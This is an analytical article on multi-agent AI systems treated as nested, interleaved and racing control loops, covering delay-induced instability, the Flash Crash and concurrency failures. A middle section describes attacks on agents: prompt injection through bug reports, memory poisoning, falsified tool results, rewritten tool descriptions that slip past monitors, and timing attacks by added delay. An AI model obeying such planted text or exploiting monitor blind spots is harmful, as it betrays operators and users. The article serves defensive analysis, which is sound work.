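# Nested and interleaved control loops in multi-agent AI systems under attack

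## Agents as control loops, and how loops nest, interleave and race

A control loop, such as a thermostat's or an autopilot's, repeatedly observes a state, decides what to do, and acts on that state. Most engineers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. It reads an input, chooses a step, takes it, reads the result, and repeats. Many of the tools and agents it calls run loops of their own. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that each tool has its own OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, "which nests, interleaves, and races".

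OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, the four steps the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe a fighter pilot's decisions. Raghavan is a computer scientist and Schneier a security specialist, and their essay is a magazine column that reports no experiments. Its main argument is about trust. A pilot who got "inside" an opponent's loop acted on current data while the opponent was still working through the previous round. An adversary attacking an AI agent doesn't need to be faster, because the agent reads what the adversary wrote, whether in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. Better accuracy doesn't solve this, because a model can interpret a hostile page perfectly and still take false facts from it. The operator can't simply cut the agent off from untrusted sources, because they also contain useful data. The essay doesn't elaborate on nesting, interleaving and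 racing, which are different arrangements that fail in different ways.

### The parts of a loop

The thermostat is the standard illustration of a control loop. It is the starting point for *Controllers*, a documentation page for Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across clusters of machines. The state is the room's temperature, the observation is the sensor's reading, the decision compares that reading with the set temperature, and the action switches the heating on or off. The fifth part, which is easy to leave out, is the delay between an observation and the moment the action based on it takes effect.

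A coding agent has the same five parts. The state might be a code repository or a running website. An observation is the text a tool returns, a decision is one call to the language model, and an action is a tool call. The delay is the time between reading a file and changing it, including the model's computing time and any wait for a person's approval.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs the cycle. Software around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. Everything has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, so Codex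 replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a threshold.

Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one to reduce costs, so the contents of a file that the agent read in round 3 are still in the prompt in round 40. If the file has changed since then, the agent has a stale view, meaning that its information about the file is out of date. Once the software has shortened the conversation, the model bases its decisions on a condensed record of its observations.

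Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the division of labour as a probability rule for the model, which can be set beside an update rule for the harness:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's record at step $t$ (its context and any lasting memory, but not the state of the outside world), $a_t$ is the action, and $o_t$ is the resulting observation. The model $\pi_\theta$ receives only $c(s_t)$, the part of $s_t$ that the harness selects, and it retains nothing between steps except what the harness's update rule $C$ feeds back in.

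Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how much this matters by running three models under three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. They had picked models with similar scores and ran each combination only twice, so the relative size of the two effects won't carry over to other cases. The results still show that nobody can predict the behaviour of such a loop from the model alone.

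An agent's control loop is supposed to end, unlike a thermostat's. The software developer Willison (2025) settles on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. He treats the goal as a stopping condition and deliberately leaves out who sets it, because in some systems another model does. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a cycle that ends when the agent completes the task or reaches an execution limit.

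### Which tools are loops

A tool runs a control loop when it checks the result of its own action and uses that result to decide what to do next, as it does if it retries, polls, plans or contains a model. A function that converts dollars into euros has no loop because it never observes the effect of its output, so Raghavan and Schneier overstate the case when they attribute a loop to every tool. Even when a tool does run a loop, "OODA loop" is often too grand a name, since a retry mechanism does nothing that Boyd would have recognised as orienting.

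Argo CD is a deployment tool that compares what is running in a Kubernetes cluster with a description stored in Git, the version-control system. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool by default attempts to synchronise the cluster once for each version of the description and does not reverse manual changes to the live cluster. With the "self-heal" option on, it reverses them after five seconds, unless the operator chooses another interval. Argo CD can also retry a failed synchronisation automatically, with growing pauses between attempts.

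An agent that calls such a service may be unable to tell which options are on. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats tools as part of the environment rather than the agent, and the agent learns about a tool only from its description and the observations it returns. This is compatible with the claim that each tool has a loop, because to the calling agent, a service that repairs itself is a part of the environment that changes on its own.

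Tools with a model inside are now ordinary products. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes web search as a loop that runs on Anthropic's servers within a single developer request. If a turn runs long, the server may pause the loop and return an unfinished answer. The developer sends that answer back to continue the loop, preferably with a limit on the number of continuations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature that lets a tool request a model's answer from the calling side. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) describes these model calls as nested inside the tool server's other functions. The current MCP draft deprecates the feature and tells tool servers to contact model providers directly. Model calls can still be nested inside tools after this change, but the calling side loses control over which model the tool uses and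 with what permissions.

### One system with all three relations

Suppose an online shop's payments time out after 10 seconds, and its owner asks an agent to raise the limit to 30. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work, splits the job between two subagents, which report back to it. A test runner checks their code, and a deployment service with self-healing keeps the live site identical to the repository. The timings below are invented, except the deployment service's, which are Argo CD's defaults.

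| Loop | Observes | Decides | Acts by | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the request, the subagents' reports | who does what, and when the job is finished | assigning tasks | minutes |
| Subagent A | payment code, test results | the next edit or command | editing files, calling the test runner | 15 seconds |
| Subagent B | settings, test results, the live site | the next edit or command | editing files, changing live settings | 15 seconds |
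| Test runner | pass or fail | whether to repeat a failed test | running a test up to three times | a few seconds |
| Deployment service | the repository and the live site | whether the two differ | restoring the repository's version | 5 seconds after a live change; checks the repository every 3 minutes |

Loops are nested when one runs to completion, or many times, inside a single step of another. The orchestrator's step "have A change the payment code" contains the whole of A's run. If A goes through 20 rounds and calls the test runner in 5 of them, that one step may include 15 executions of the same failing test. An inner loop of $n$ rounds, each lasting $d$ seconds, keeps the outer loop waiting for $n \times d$ seconds. If each of A's 20 rounds takes 15 seconds, the wait is 300 seconds, so anything the orchestrator read about the repository before delegating is at least five minutes old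 at its next decision. The orchestrator doesn't see the 20 rounds either. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, its coding agent, each subagent works in its own context window and returns only results. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party blog post, reports that since June 2026 these subagents can start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep.

Interleaved loops run at the same time, and their reads and writes of shared state alternate. For example, A and B both work in the shop's repository. A reads the settings file, B reads it, A saves a change, and B then saves a different change based on the version it read before A's change. Interleaving isn't always harmful. A Kubernetes cluster runs many controllers at once, and two of them may create the same kind of object, but labels on the objects keep each controller from deleting what the other made. Claude Code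 can instead give each session or subagent a separate copy of the files, which Anthropic calls a worktree, though somebody still has to merge the copies later.

A race occurs when the outcome depends on which loop acts first. Suppose B tests the new limit before saving any change to the repository. It sets the limit on the live site directly to 30 seconds and asks the test runner for a trial payment that takes 12 seconds to go through. If the payment starts three seconds later, it runs under the new limit and succeeds. If the test runner is busy and starts the payment after seven seconds, the deployment service has already restored the old limit, and the payment fails. The test runner reports the failure correctly, and the deployment service has done what its operator configured it to do, but B wrongly concludes that 30 seconds is too short.

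The relation between two loops can change. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* mentions a key that sends a slow subagent to the background while the main conversation continues. Until someone presses it, the subagent's loop runs inside one step of its parent's loop. Afterwards the two loops interleave, and they may race if they touch the same files. Most interleavings are not races. If A had been editing payment code and B the user manual, the repository would have ended up the same whatever the order of their steps.

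### What an attacker may control

Text that a language model reads as data can give it a new goal, whereas a false reading only makes a thermostat heat the room to the wrong temperature. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, subagent A might open a bug report to learn about the bug, find a line telling the reader to skip the tests, and skip them. Raghavan and Schneier credit Willison with identifying this class of attack in 2022, and they attribute it to the architecture, in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Codex attaches roles to the parts of its prompt to indicate how much weight each should have, but tool output still ends up in the same prompt as the user's request.

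We don't know whether this can be fixed. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* states flatly that the problem is unsolvable, but a paragraph later it concedes, more defensibly, that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune.

An attacker's options depend on which part of the loop they can reach. Most published threat models begin with the content of observations. The "external content attacker" in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of an autonomous agent, has no access to the system and works only through web pages, files and the responses of online services. The agent takes in this content as an observation and keeps it in its record, where it influences every later decision. In *LoopTrap* (2026), this includes the decision to stop. The content can also persist after the task ends. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026),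 the attacker supplies text that the agent saves to long-term memory as if it were a user's preference. Long after the attacker has gone, that text steers the agent's choice of tools.

The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* (2026) has closer access. It intercepts a single agent's tool calls and can replace a limited number of the results, but it cannot read the messages between agents. In the shop, this attacker could falsify a few of A's test results but could not see what A tells the orchestrator.

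Control over timing is a separate power that lets an attacker delay loops or change the order in which they act. The attacker in *LoopTrap* lacks it because all hostile content must be prepared before the agent encounters it. The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* has some, since it can wait for the round in which a false result does the most damage. Raghavan and Schneier consider a loop's speed irrelevant once an adversary controls what it observes, though they add that a faster loop leaves less time for verification, as part of a trade-off in which a system can have only two of "fast, smart, secure". This dismisses speed, Boyd's original concern, too quickly. An attacker who can only flood the shop's test runner with jobs will still make B's successful trial fail, and a filter for false or hostile text will find nothing because everything B reads is true.

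Tool descriptions are a less obvious point of attack. An agent's prompt lists the available tools with a few words on what each does, and the model reads this list before it observes anything else. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), the adversary rewrites the description of a harmless tool and leaves its code untouched. In the paper's example, the altered description of a backup tool leads the model to plan an extra step with a different tool that sends email. The agent never needs to call the backup tool, so a monitor that inspects only the calls to that tool and their results would miss the attack. The attack targets the loop's decision step through the context that precedes it. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation, so checking the descriptions only at the start is not enough.

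Raghavan and Schneier also list poisoned training data as a risk, one that can arise months or years before the model is used. Poisoning alters the model before any loop starts, and it can make each of the other positions easier to exploit.

An attacker is strongest when it controls a participating agent, whether it smuggled the agent in as a plugin or took it over later. If B is hostile, the orchestrator observes what B reports, A reads state that includes B's edits, and B chooses when to report and when to edit. B may also be able to reach A without going through the orchestrator. In the agent teams in Anthropic's Claude Code, teammates message each other directly as well as the session that leads them. B can also start out honest, because a subagent that has followed an instruction in a bug report sends its next message over the same connections, and with the same permissions, as one that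 an attacker built.

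## How delay and over-correction make coupled loops unstable

An honest agent that reads only true information can still do damage if it corrects too strongly or too late. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to keep the right number of payment servers running. Each round, the agent checks a dashboard that shows how many more servers are running than the traffic needs, then stops or starts some. The dashboard runs one round behind. With 10 servers too many, the agent stops 7, leaving 3 too many. In the next round the dashboard still shows a surplus of 10, so the agent stops another 7, and the shop is now 4 servers short.

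### Gain and delay in one equation

Two numbers describe this loop. The gain, $k$, is how strongly the agent corrects for each unit of error it observes, here 0.7. The delay, $d$, is the age of the observation in rounds, here 1. If $x(t)$ is the surplus in round $t$, then

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

and the surplus settles at zero only if

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

Levin and May published this result in a population biology journal, in *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* states it as an exact condition, under which the loop settles exactly when the gain is inside the range. The upper limit is 2 when the reading is current, 1 when it is one round old, 0.618 at two rounds and 0.445 at three. For a long delay of $d$ rounds, the limit is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

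To derive the limit for a delay of one round, we try a solution of the form $x(t)=\lambda^t$. This gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + k = 0$, whose two roots multiply to $k$. If $k$ is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, so the surplus swings back and forth. Each root then has size $\sqrt{k}$, so the swings shrink if $k$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At $k = 0.7$, they shrink by about 16% a round.

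If $k$ is 1/4 or less, the surplus falls to zero without swinging. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the general form of this stricter limit, which is $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$ for readings $d$ rounds old. The limit matters wherever overshooting does serious harm. Running a few extra servers costs the shop a little money, but payments fail if it runs too few. An agent with readings one round old can rule out overshooting into a shortage only by correcting at most a quarter of the error at a time.

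The table shows the surplus over three runs. Each run starts with the surplus at 10, where it has been long enough that the old readings are also 10.

| Round | One agent, reading one round old | Two agents, reading one round old | One agent, reading two rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | −18 | −4 |
| 3 | −6.1 | −12.4 | −11 |
| 4 | −3.3 | 12.8 | −13.1 |
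| 5 | 1.0 | 30.2 | −10.3 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −2.6 |
| 7 | 2.6 | −30.0 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −47.1 | 13.8 |

The single agent with readings one round old overshoots and then settles. When two such agents watch the same dashboard, each stops 7 servers, so together they act like one agent with a gain of 1.4, and the swings grow by 18% a round. Testing either agent alone would not reveal a fault. In general, $n$ agents with gain $k$ that correct the same error have a combined gain of $nk$. If each has a gain of 0.3 and the readings are one round old, three agents settle, but adding a fourth makes the swings grow.

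Having two agents doesn't necessarily make the loops unstable. The instability comes from combining strong correction with old information. With current readings, a gain of 1.4 is within the limit of 2, and the surplus would settle toward zero (10, −4, 1.6, −0.64).

In the last column, an attacker has delayed the dashboard by one more round, perhaps by flooding the monitoring service with requests. The extra delay lowers the stability limit from 1 to 0.618, below the agent's 0.7. The swings now grow slowly, from −13.1 in round 4 to 15.6 in round 9 and −18.2 in round 14. Every number the agent read was genuine, and the run matches the harmless one for the first two rounds.

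Falsifying the dashboard does less damage in this model than adding delay, because false readings of limited size have a limited effect on a stable loop, while delay can make the loop unstable. If an attacker adds 2 to every reading, the agent still settles, but with 2 servers too few. The attacker could do somewhat better by raising and lowering the false amount in step with the loop's own swing, about one cycle every seven rounds. The surplus would then swing at most almost three times as far as the false amount.

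The limit on the gain depends on the delay measured in rounds, not seconds, so a faster agent is less stable unless someone also reduces its gain. If the dashboard lags by 60 seconds and a round takes 15 seconds, the delay is 4 rounds and the limit is 0.347. A model that works twice as fast raises the delay to 8 rounds and lowers the limit to 0.185.

### Waiting for the last correction to show

One remedy is to act less often. If the agent with readings one round old corrects only every second round, each reading includes its previous correction, and nothing has changed since. The surplus falls from 10 to 3, 0.9 and then 0.27 at successive decisions. Two agents that both wait like this also settle.

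Time-scale separation makes the outer loop much slower than the inner loop, so that the inner loop settles between outer decisions. The delay may lie in the inner loop rather than in the dashboard. If the dashboard is current but the deployment service needs a round to start or stop servers, the equation is the same. An agent that issues a new order before the service has carried out the last one is correcting an error that is already being fixed.

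Waiting also makes a timing attack harder. If the agent decides every second round, an attacker has to add three rounds of lag, instead of one, to make the swings grow. It is safer still for the agent to wait for a reading time-stamped after its last correction took effect. An attacker who can delay readings but can't forge the time stamps can then slow the loop down but can't make it overshoot. Waiting also slows the agent's response, which may be unacceptable if traffic can double within a minute.

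### Latency, failed calls and wrong answers

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this thinking in a survey of systems where a language model helps control robots, vehicles, power grids and networks. It matches the model's familiar defects with problems that control engineers have studied for decades. The time the model takes to answer acts as a delay. A call that fails or times out acts as a dropout, the engineers' term for a message that never arrives. A plausible but wrong answer acts as a disturbance, because the system acts on it. Rate limits correspond to limited communication capacity, and the model's numbers are coarse because it can only output tokens.

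The correspondence is useful because it brings established methods with it, and because a designer who applies it has to settle details such as what happens when a call fails. Du and Chan assume that the system keeps its last setting. Suppose the shop's agent has cut the surplus from 10 servers to 3 when its next call fails. If the software keeps the same number of servers running, the surplus stays at 3 and the shop has lost one round. If the software repeats the last change, it stops another 7 servers and leaves the shop 4 short.

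Wrong answers are harder to fit in. Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal setting plus an error $\delta$, and assume that large errors are rare:

$$P(\lVert\delta\rVert > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

From this, Du and Chan derive a conditional statement about stability. If the rest of the loop, given ideal settings, responds to limited disturbances with limited deviations, then the loop with the language model in it should end up within some band around its target. The band widens with the size of the model's errors and with the time between calls. Du and Chan offer this "as a design template, not a theorem", since anyone who uses it has to show that the assumptions hold for their own system. They also name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

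The assumption about rare errors is the weakest assumption for a system under attack, because it describes errors that occur by chance. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page chooses the error, and perhaps its timing. The assumption is a strong one even without an attacker, and Du and Chan note that language models lack the boundedness that analyses of other learned controllers rely on. Their correspondence is therefore more reliable for delays and dropouts, which an operator can measure, than for wrong answers. They favour designs in which the model only adjusts the goals and limits of a faster conventional controller.

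### A shared budget for stability

An agent that can change its own way of working has more ways to become unstable than a thermostat has. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent inside a control loop that may adjust its parameters, switch between strategies, rearrange its workflow and revise its goals while it runs. With the symbols simplified, they prove that the system settles if

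$$\gamma > a\rho + b\eta + cD + \frac{\ln\nu_1}{T_1} + \frac{\ln\nu_2}{T_2}$$

They call this a stability budget. The rate at which the loop would remove errors if the agent changed nothing about itself is $\gamma$, and the terms on the right count against it. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The term $a\rho$ is the effect of adjusting parameters at speed $\rho$, and $b\eta$ is the effect of revising goals at speed $\eta$. The term $cD$ is the effect of delay, where $D$ is the maximum total delay from sensing, reasoning, calling tools and replanning. The last two terms are the effects of switching strategies and rearranging the workflow. Each switch may enlarge the error, measured in a suitable way, by a factor of up to $\nu$, so the effect of switching grows as the average time $T$ between switches gets shorter.

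Rapid switching between two strategies can be unstable even when each is stable on its own, because each switch can add more error than the next strategy has time to remove. Eslami and Yu point out that an agent can cause this by always choosing whichever strategy looks best at the moment. Their remedy is hysteresis, a rule that lets the agent switch only when the evidence for the other strategy has passed a threshold by a clear margin.

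The budget was tested on a small simulated system with two strategies, each stable on its own. In these runs, switching strategy also changed the workflow, so a single term covers both.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of error removal | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adjusting parameters | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 (delay 0.03 s) | 0.500 (delay 0.20 s) |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 s) | 1.971 (every 0.4 s) |
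| Left over | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The system that stayed within its budget returned to its target, and the other diverged. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remaining budget is a reliable early indicator of instability, but two runs are too few to show this. The unstable run exceeded its budget by so much that it provides no evidence about cases near the limit. Their theorem guarantees stability when the remaining budget is positive, but it doesn't imply instability when the remaining budget is negative.

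They did test the limit for switching alone, without delay or adjustment. Their formula predicts that the system is stable if switches are at least 1.30 seconds apart, but they report the boundary in simulation as about 1.2 seconds in one place and about 1.35 in another. If 1.35 is right, the system was unstable between 1.30 and about 1.35 seconds, where the formula predicts stability, and the constants they estimated were slightly too optimistic.

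The budget still shows how one part of a system can use up the safety margin of another. In the stable run, the remaining 0.217 would cover less than 0.09 seconds of additional delay. An attacker who adds 0.09 seconds of delay removes the guarantee without touching the agent, its strategies or its data. Eslami and Yu observe that in a multi-agent system, different agents may control the speed of adjustment, the delays and the switching, so no single agent can check whether the total is still within budget. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but their theorem covers only one agent. They acknowledge that the constants may be hard to determine when the agent is a language model.

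### Language models in traffic

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) describes an experiment in which many language-model loops act on one another. The experiment recreates in simulation a well-known 2008 study by Sugiyama and colleagues, who asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the track. In the simulation, a language model, GLM-4-Flash, drove the cars. Every half second of simulated time, it received a car's speed, the gap to the car in front, the difference in speed between the two, and the last five seconds of these values, and it returned a change of speed. Ordinary code overrode the model when a collision threatened.

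When the language model drove all 22 cars, waves formed again, and the average speed was 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.1. When a standard mathematical model of driving controlled the cars, they moved at a steady 7.8 metres per second. With 22 cars on the track, jams formed in 6 of 11 runs when the language model drove five of them, and in all 10 runs when it drove six. With 18 cars, jams formed when it drove about nine, and with 14 cars, when it drove about eleven. With 10 cars, which left gaps of more than 18 metres, no jam formed even when the language model drove every car.

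The logs show that the model disturbed the traffic by giving cars in similar situations opposite corrections. In one case, three neighbouring cars were travelling at the same speed with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. The model slowed two of them slightly and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap. At least one pair of similarly placed cars received opposite corrections in 17.8% of one run's decision rounds. Safe distances came up regularly in the model's written reasoning, so each decision looked sensible when read alone. On a crowded track, the small speed differences closed the gaps until one car braked hard, and the braking spread backwards from car to car.

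Random disturbance doesn't seem to explain the result. Adding noise to conventionally driven cars produced a standard deviation of at most 0.37 in the main comparisons, and lowering the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, changed little. Qi and Guan conclude that they have found a new mechanism, but they have no comparison with a fleet in which the model's cars all share the same target speed, which would help to test that conclusion. A more ordinary explanation is that this particular model drives poorly and often overreacts. The collision-avoidance code calmed the traffic on balance, though it may pass disturbances along. Qi and Guan describe it as amplifying the waves, but the deviation rose from 2.1 to 3.0 when they reduced the code to a minimum.

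The experiment supports the part of the theory about coupled corrections but not the part about delay. In a separate test, conventionally driven cars with a half-second delay stayed stable. The model's computing time can't have played a role either. A 300-second simulation took an estimated 10 to 15 hours to run, so the simulated clock must have paused while the model computed its answers, whereas real cars would have kept moving.

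These results come from one language model with one prompt in Chinese, and from cars in single file, where a disturbance can only pass to the car behind. A doubled track with 44 cars at the same density was more stable. Software agents that share a repository or a set of servers aren't lined up like that, and Qi and Guan accept that other arrangements may behave quite differently. The thresholds of five, nine and eleven cars are of no use outside this simulation. The benefit of slack may carry over, since a system with slack absorbed the same inconsistent decisions that jammed a system without it.

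### The Flash Crash of 2010

Fast automated loops have interacted in financial markets for much longer. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

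According to their account, a large trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, values them at over 4 billion dollars in his statement *Crash Cart*. The trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). This rule makes sense if high volume means that many buyers are present. It didn't mean that on this afternoon, because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them, largely to each other. The regulators' staffs call this a "hot-potato" effect in a passage reprinted by Mother Jones (2010). In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200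 more than before. The resale raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

In this loop, the algorithm's own sales added to the quantity it measured, whereas the server example involved correcting an error. If each contract the algorithm sold led to $m$ contracts of trading in the next minute, each sale would cause it to sell another $0.09m$ contracts. With $m=5$, it would sell 1.8 times as much in total as it would have without the feedback. Above about $m=11$, sales would keep growing until the order ran out or something intervened. These values of $m$ are illustrative, not measured.

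Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, and in the last four and a half minutes the price fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't execute any. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the unchanged algorithm went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause was evidently long enough to break up the rapid resale and bring in buyers who could absorb the algorithm's orders.

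Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that the regulators' explanation hadn't convinced everyone in the business and that the hot-potato trading might not be the real cause. Chilton himself saw no single cause, since bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and they carried the shock from one market to the next. The data firm Nanex blamed "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods the market with so many orders that competitors' programs fall behind. If Nanex was right, someone did to rival traders what the attacker in the server example does to the dashboard. The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a collapse together even when each follows its instructions, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse any one loop caused.

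### Where the analogy fails

The selling algorithm had a stated gain of 9%, but a language agent has no stated gain. In one run of the traffic study, the model left the speed unchanged in 44% of its decisions. When it did change the speed, the changes averaged about 1.2 metres per second and varied by about the same amount, and it sometimes responded to similar situations in opposite ways. In the equation, a correction in the wrong direction is a negative gain, which makes the error grow from the first round even when the reading is up to date. An operator could measure an agent's average gain by showing it the same error many times, but the result might not hold after a new prompt, a longer conversation or an update to the model.

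Much of what agents work on isn't a quantity, so the limits of 1 and 0.618 don't apply to it. If two subagents see the same failing test and both repair the code, their repairs don't add up like numbers. They may write the same fix twice, or two fixes that are each correct but break the program together. An operator can still ask how many loops respond to the same signal, and how old the signal is when they act on it.

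A language agent may also do better than the equation predicts. Its prompt records its own actions, so it can work out that the dashboard is one round behind and that, because it stopped 7 servers a round ago, the true surplus must be 3. If it always makes this adjustment, it settles without overshooting. Even two agents settle if each adjusts only for its own last action. But the adjustment depends on knowing the delay. If an agent with a gain of 0.7 adjusts for a one-round delay after an attacker has increased the delay to two rounds, it subtracts the wrong amount each time, and its errors eventually grow by about 3% a round.

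## Interleaved reads and writes on shared state, and how to order them

Two agents that never over-correct can still produce a wrong result together when each relies on something the other is changing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

Each deployment on a cluster runs an image, which is a packaged copy of a program. A faulty update had put a bad image on three deployments, including one called geo. The repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. The canary agent had to read geo's current image and use it to create a canary, a separate copy of geo that receives a small share of live traffic so that operators can try out a release on a few users.

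| Time | Event | Stale view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Three deployments have the bad image | |
| 0 to 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three to fix | |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's image, which is the bad one | |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates the canary with the bad image | The repair agent's list lacks the canary |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent restores the right image on its three deployments | The canary agent still takes the bad image for geo's current one |

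Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. No alarm went off because the canary had no running copies yet. The operators would have found out at the next release, when the canary began to serve customers.

The recorded result couldn't have happened if the agents had run one after the other, in either order. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the restored image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four bad deployments instead of three, and the canary would still have ended up with the right image.

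Lyu and colleagues conclude that "no stronger model would act differently", since every step was correct when the agent took it. That is slightly overstated, because the repair agent's closing check did list the canary, and the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious model might have looked at the canary's image. But it would have had to look again without any sign that something had changed, and before every step an agent can't recheck everything it has already read.

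### Stale reads, lost updates and serializability

A read is stale if another agent changes the value while the reader is still relying on it. The canary agent's reading of geo's image and the repair agent's list of deployments are both stale reads. A lost update is a write that another agent overwrites without having seen it. In the online shop, subagent B caused a lost update when it saved its version of the settings file over A's.

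Serializability rules out both kinds of damage. A concurrent run is serializable if it has the same result as running the same agents one after another in some order. In Lyu and colleagues' formulation, every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and every object must end with the value that order would have left.

Database engineers check whether a run is serializable by drawing arrows between the agents. Whenever two agents access the same object and at least one of them writes to it, an arrow runs from the agent that accessed it first to the other. If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable, and running the agents one at a time in any order that follows the arrows gives the same result. In the Kubernetes case, the repair agent read the list of deployments before the canary agent added to it, so one arrow runs from repair to canary. The canary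 agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so another arrow runs from canary to repair. These arrows form a loop, because each agent would have to come before the other. The check is stricter than necessary, because some runs with a loop still end correctly.

Databases have had to deal with such conflicts for half a century, but their transactions usually last milliseconds, while an agent may think for minutes between reading a value and acting on it. Suppose that other agents change each object at random moments, $\lambda$ times a minute on average. If an agent relies on $n$ objects for $d$ minutes, the probability that at least one of them changes in that time is

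$$P = 1 - e^{-n\lambda d}$$

If an object changes on average once every ten minutes, a database transaction that relies on it for five milliseconds has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a stale read. For an agent that thinks for three minutes, the chance is 26%, and if it relies on ten such objects, 95%. The rate of change is invented, but agents do read many objects, since they search whole repositories and list whole clusters before they start. These probabilities include every change, even one that makes no difference to the agent's plan, such as a new line in a log file.

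### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency failures that people call something else. In their main example, one coding agent reads a file of helper functions and writes a program that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. The program no longer runs, even though both agents did their jobs properly. In another example, one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The second agent sent the right message to the right place, but most observers would still call this poor communication.

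Yang and colleagues support the argument mainly with failure counts from other studies. The best known comes from the MAST taxonomy, which classes 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state, but the figure doesn't show that.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure based on more than 200 execution traces from seven multi-agent systems. In the six kinds classed as inter-agent misalignment, an agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts away from the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent has told it, or acts against its own reasoning. None of the six is a stale read or a lost update. A stale read could explain some of the ignored messages, but an agent can act against its own reasoning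 even when no other agent is involved.

At least some of these systems also ran their agents in turns. Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT as an assembly line, and Lyu and colleagues cite it as an example of a system that runs one agent at a time. ChatDev goes through the phases of a software project, such as design, coding and testing. In HyperAgent, AppWorld and Magentic-One, a central agent hands work to specialised ones, but it isn't clear from the description of the architecture whether these work in parallel or one by one. Agents that take turns can still hold stale views, but they don't read and write simultaneously like the agents in Yang and colleagues' examples.

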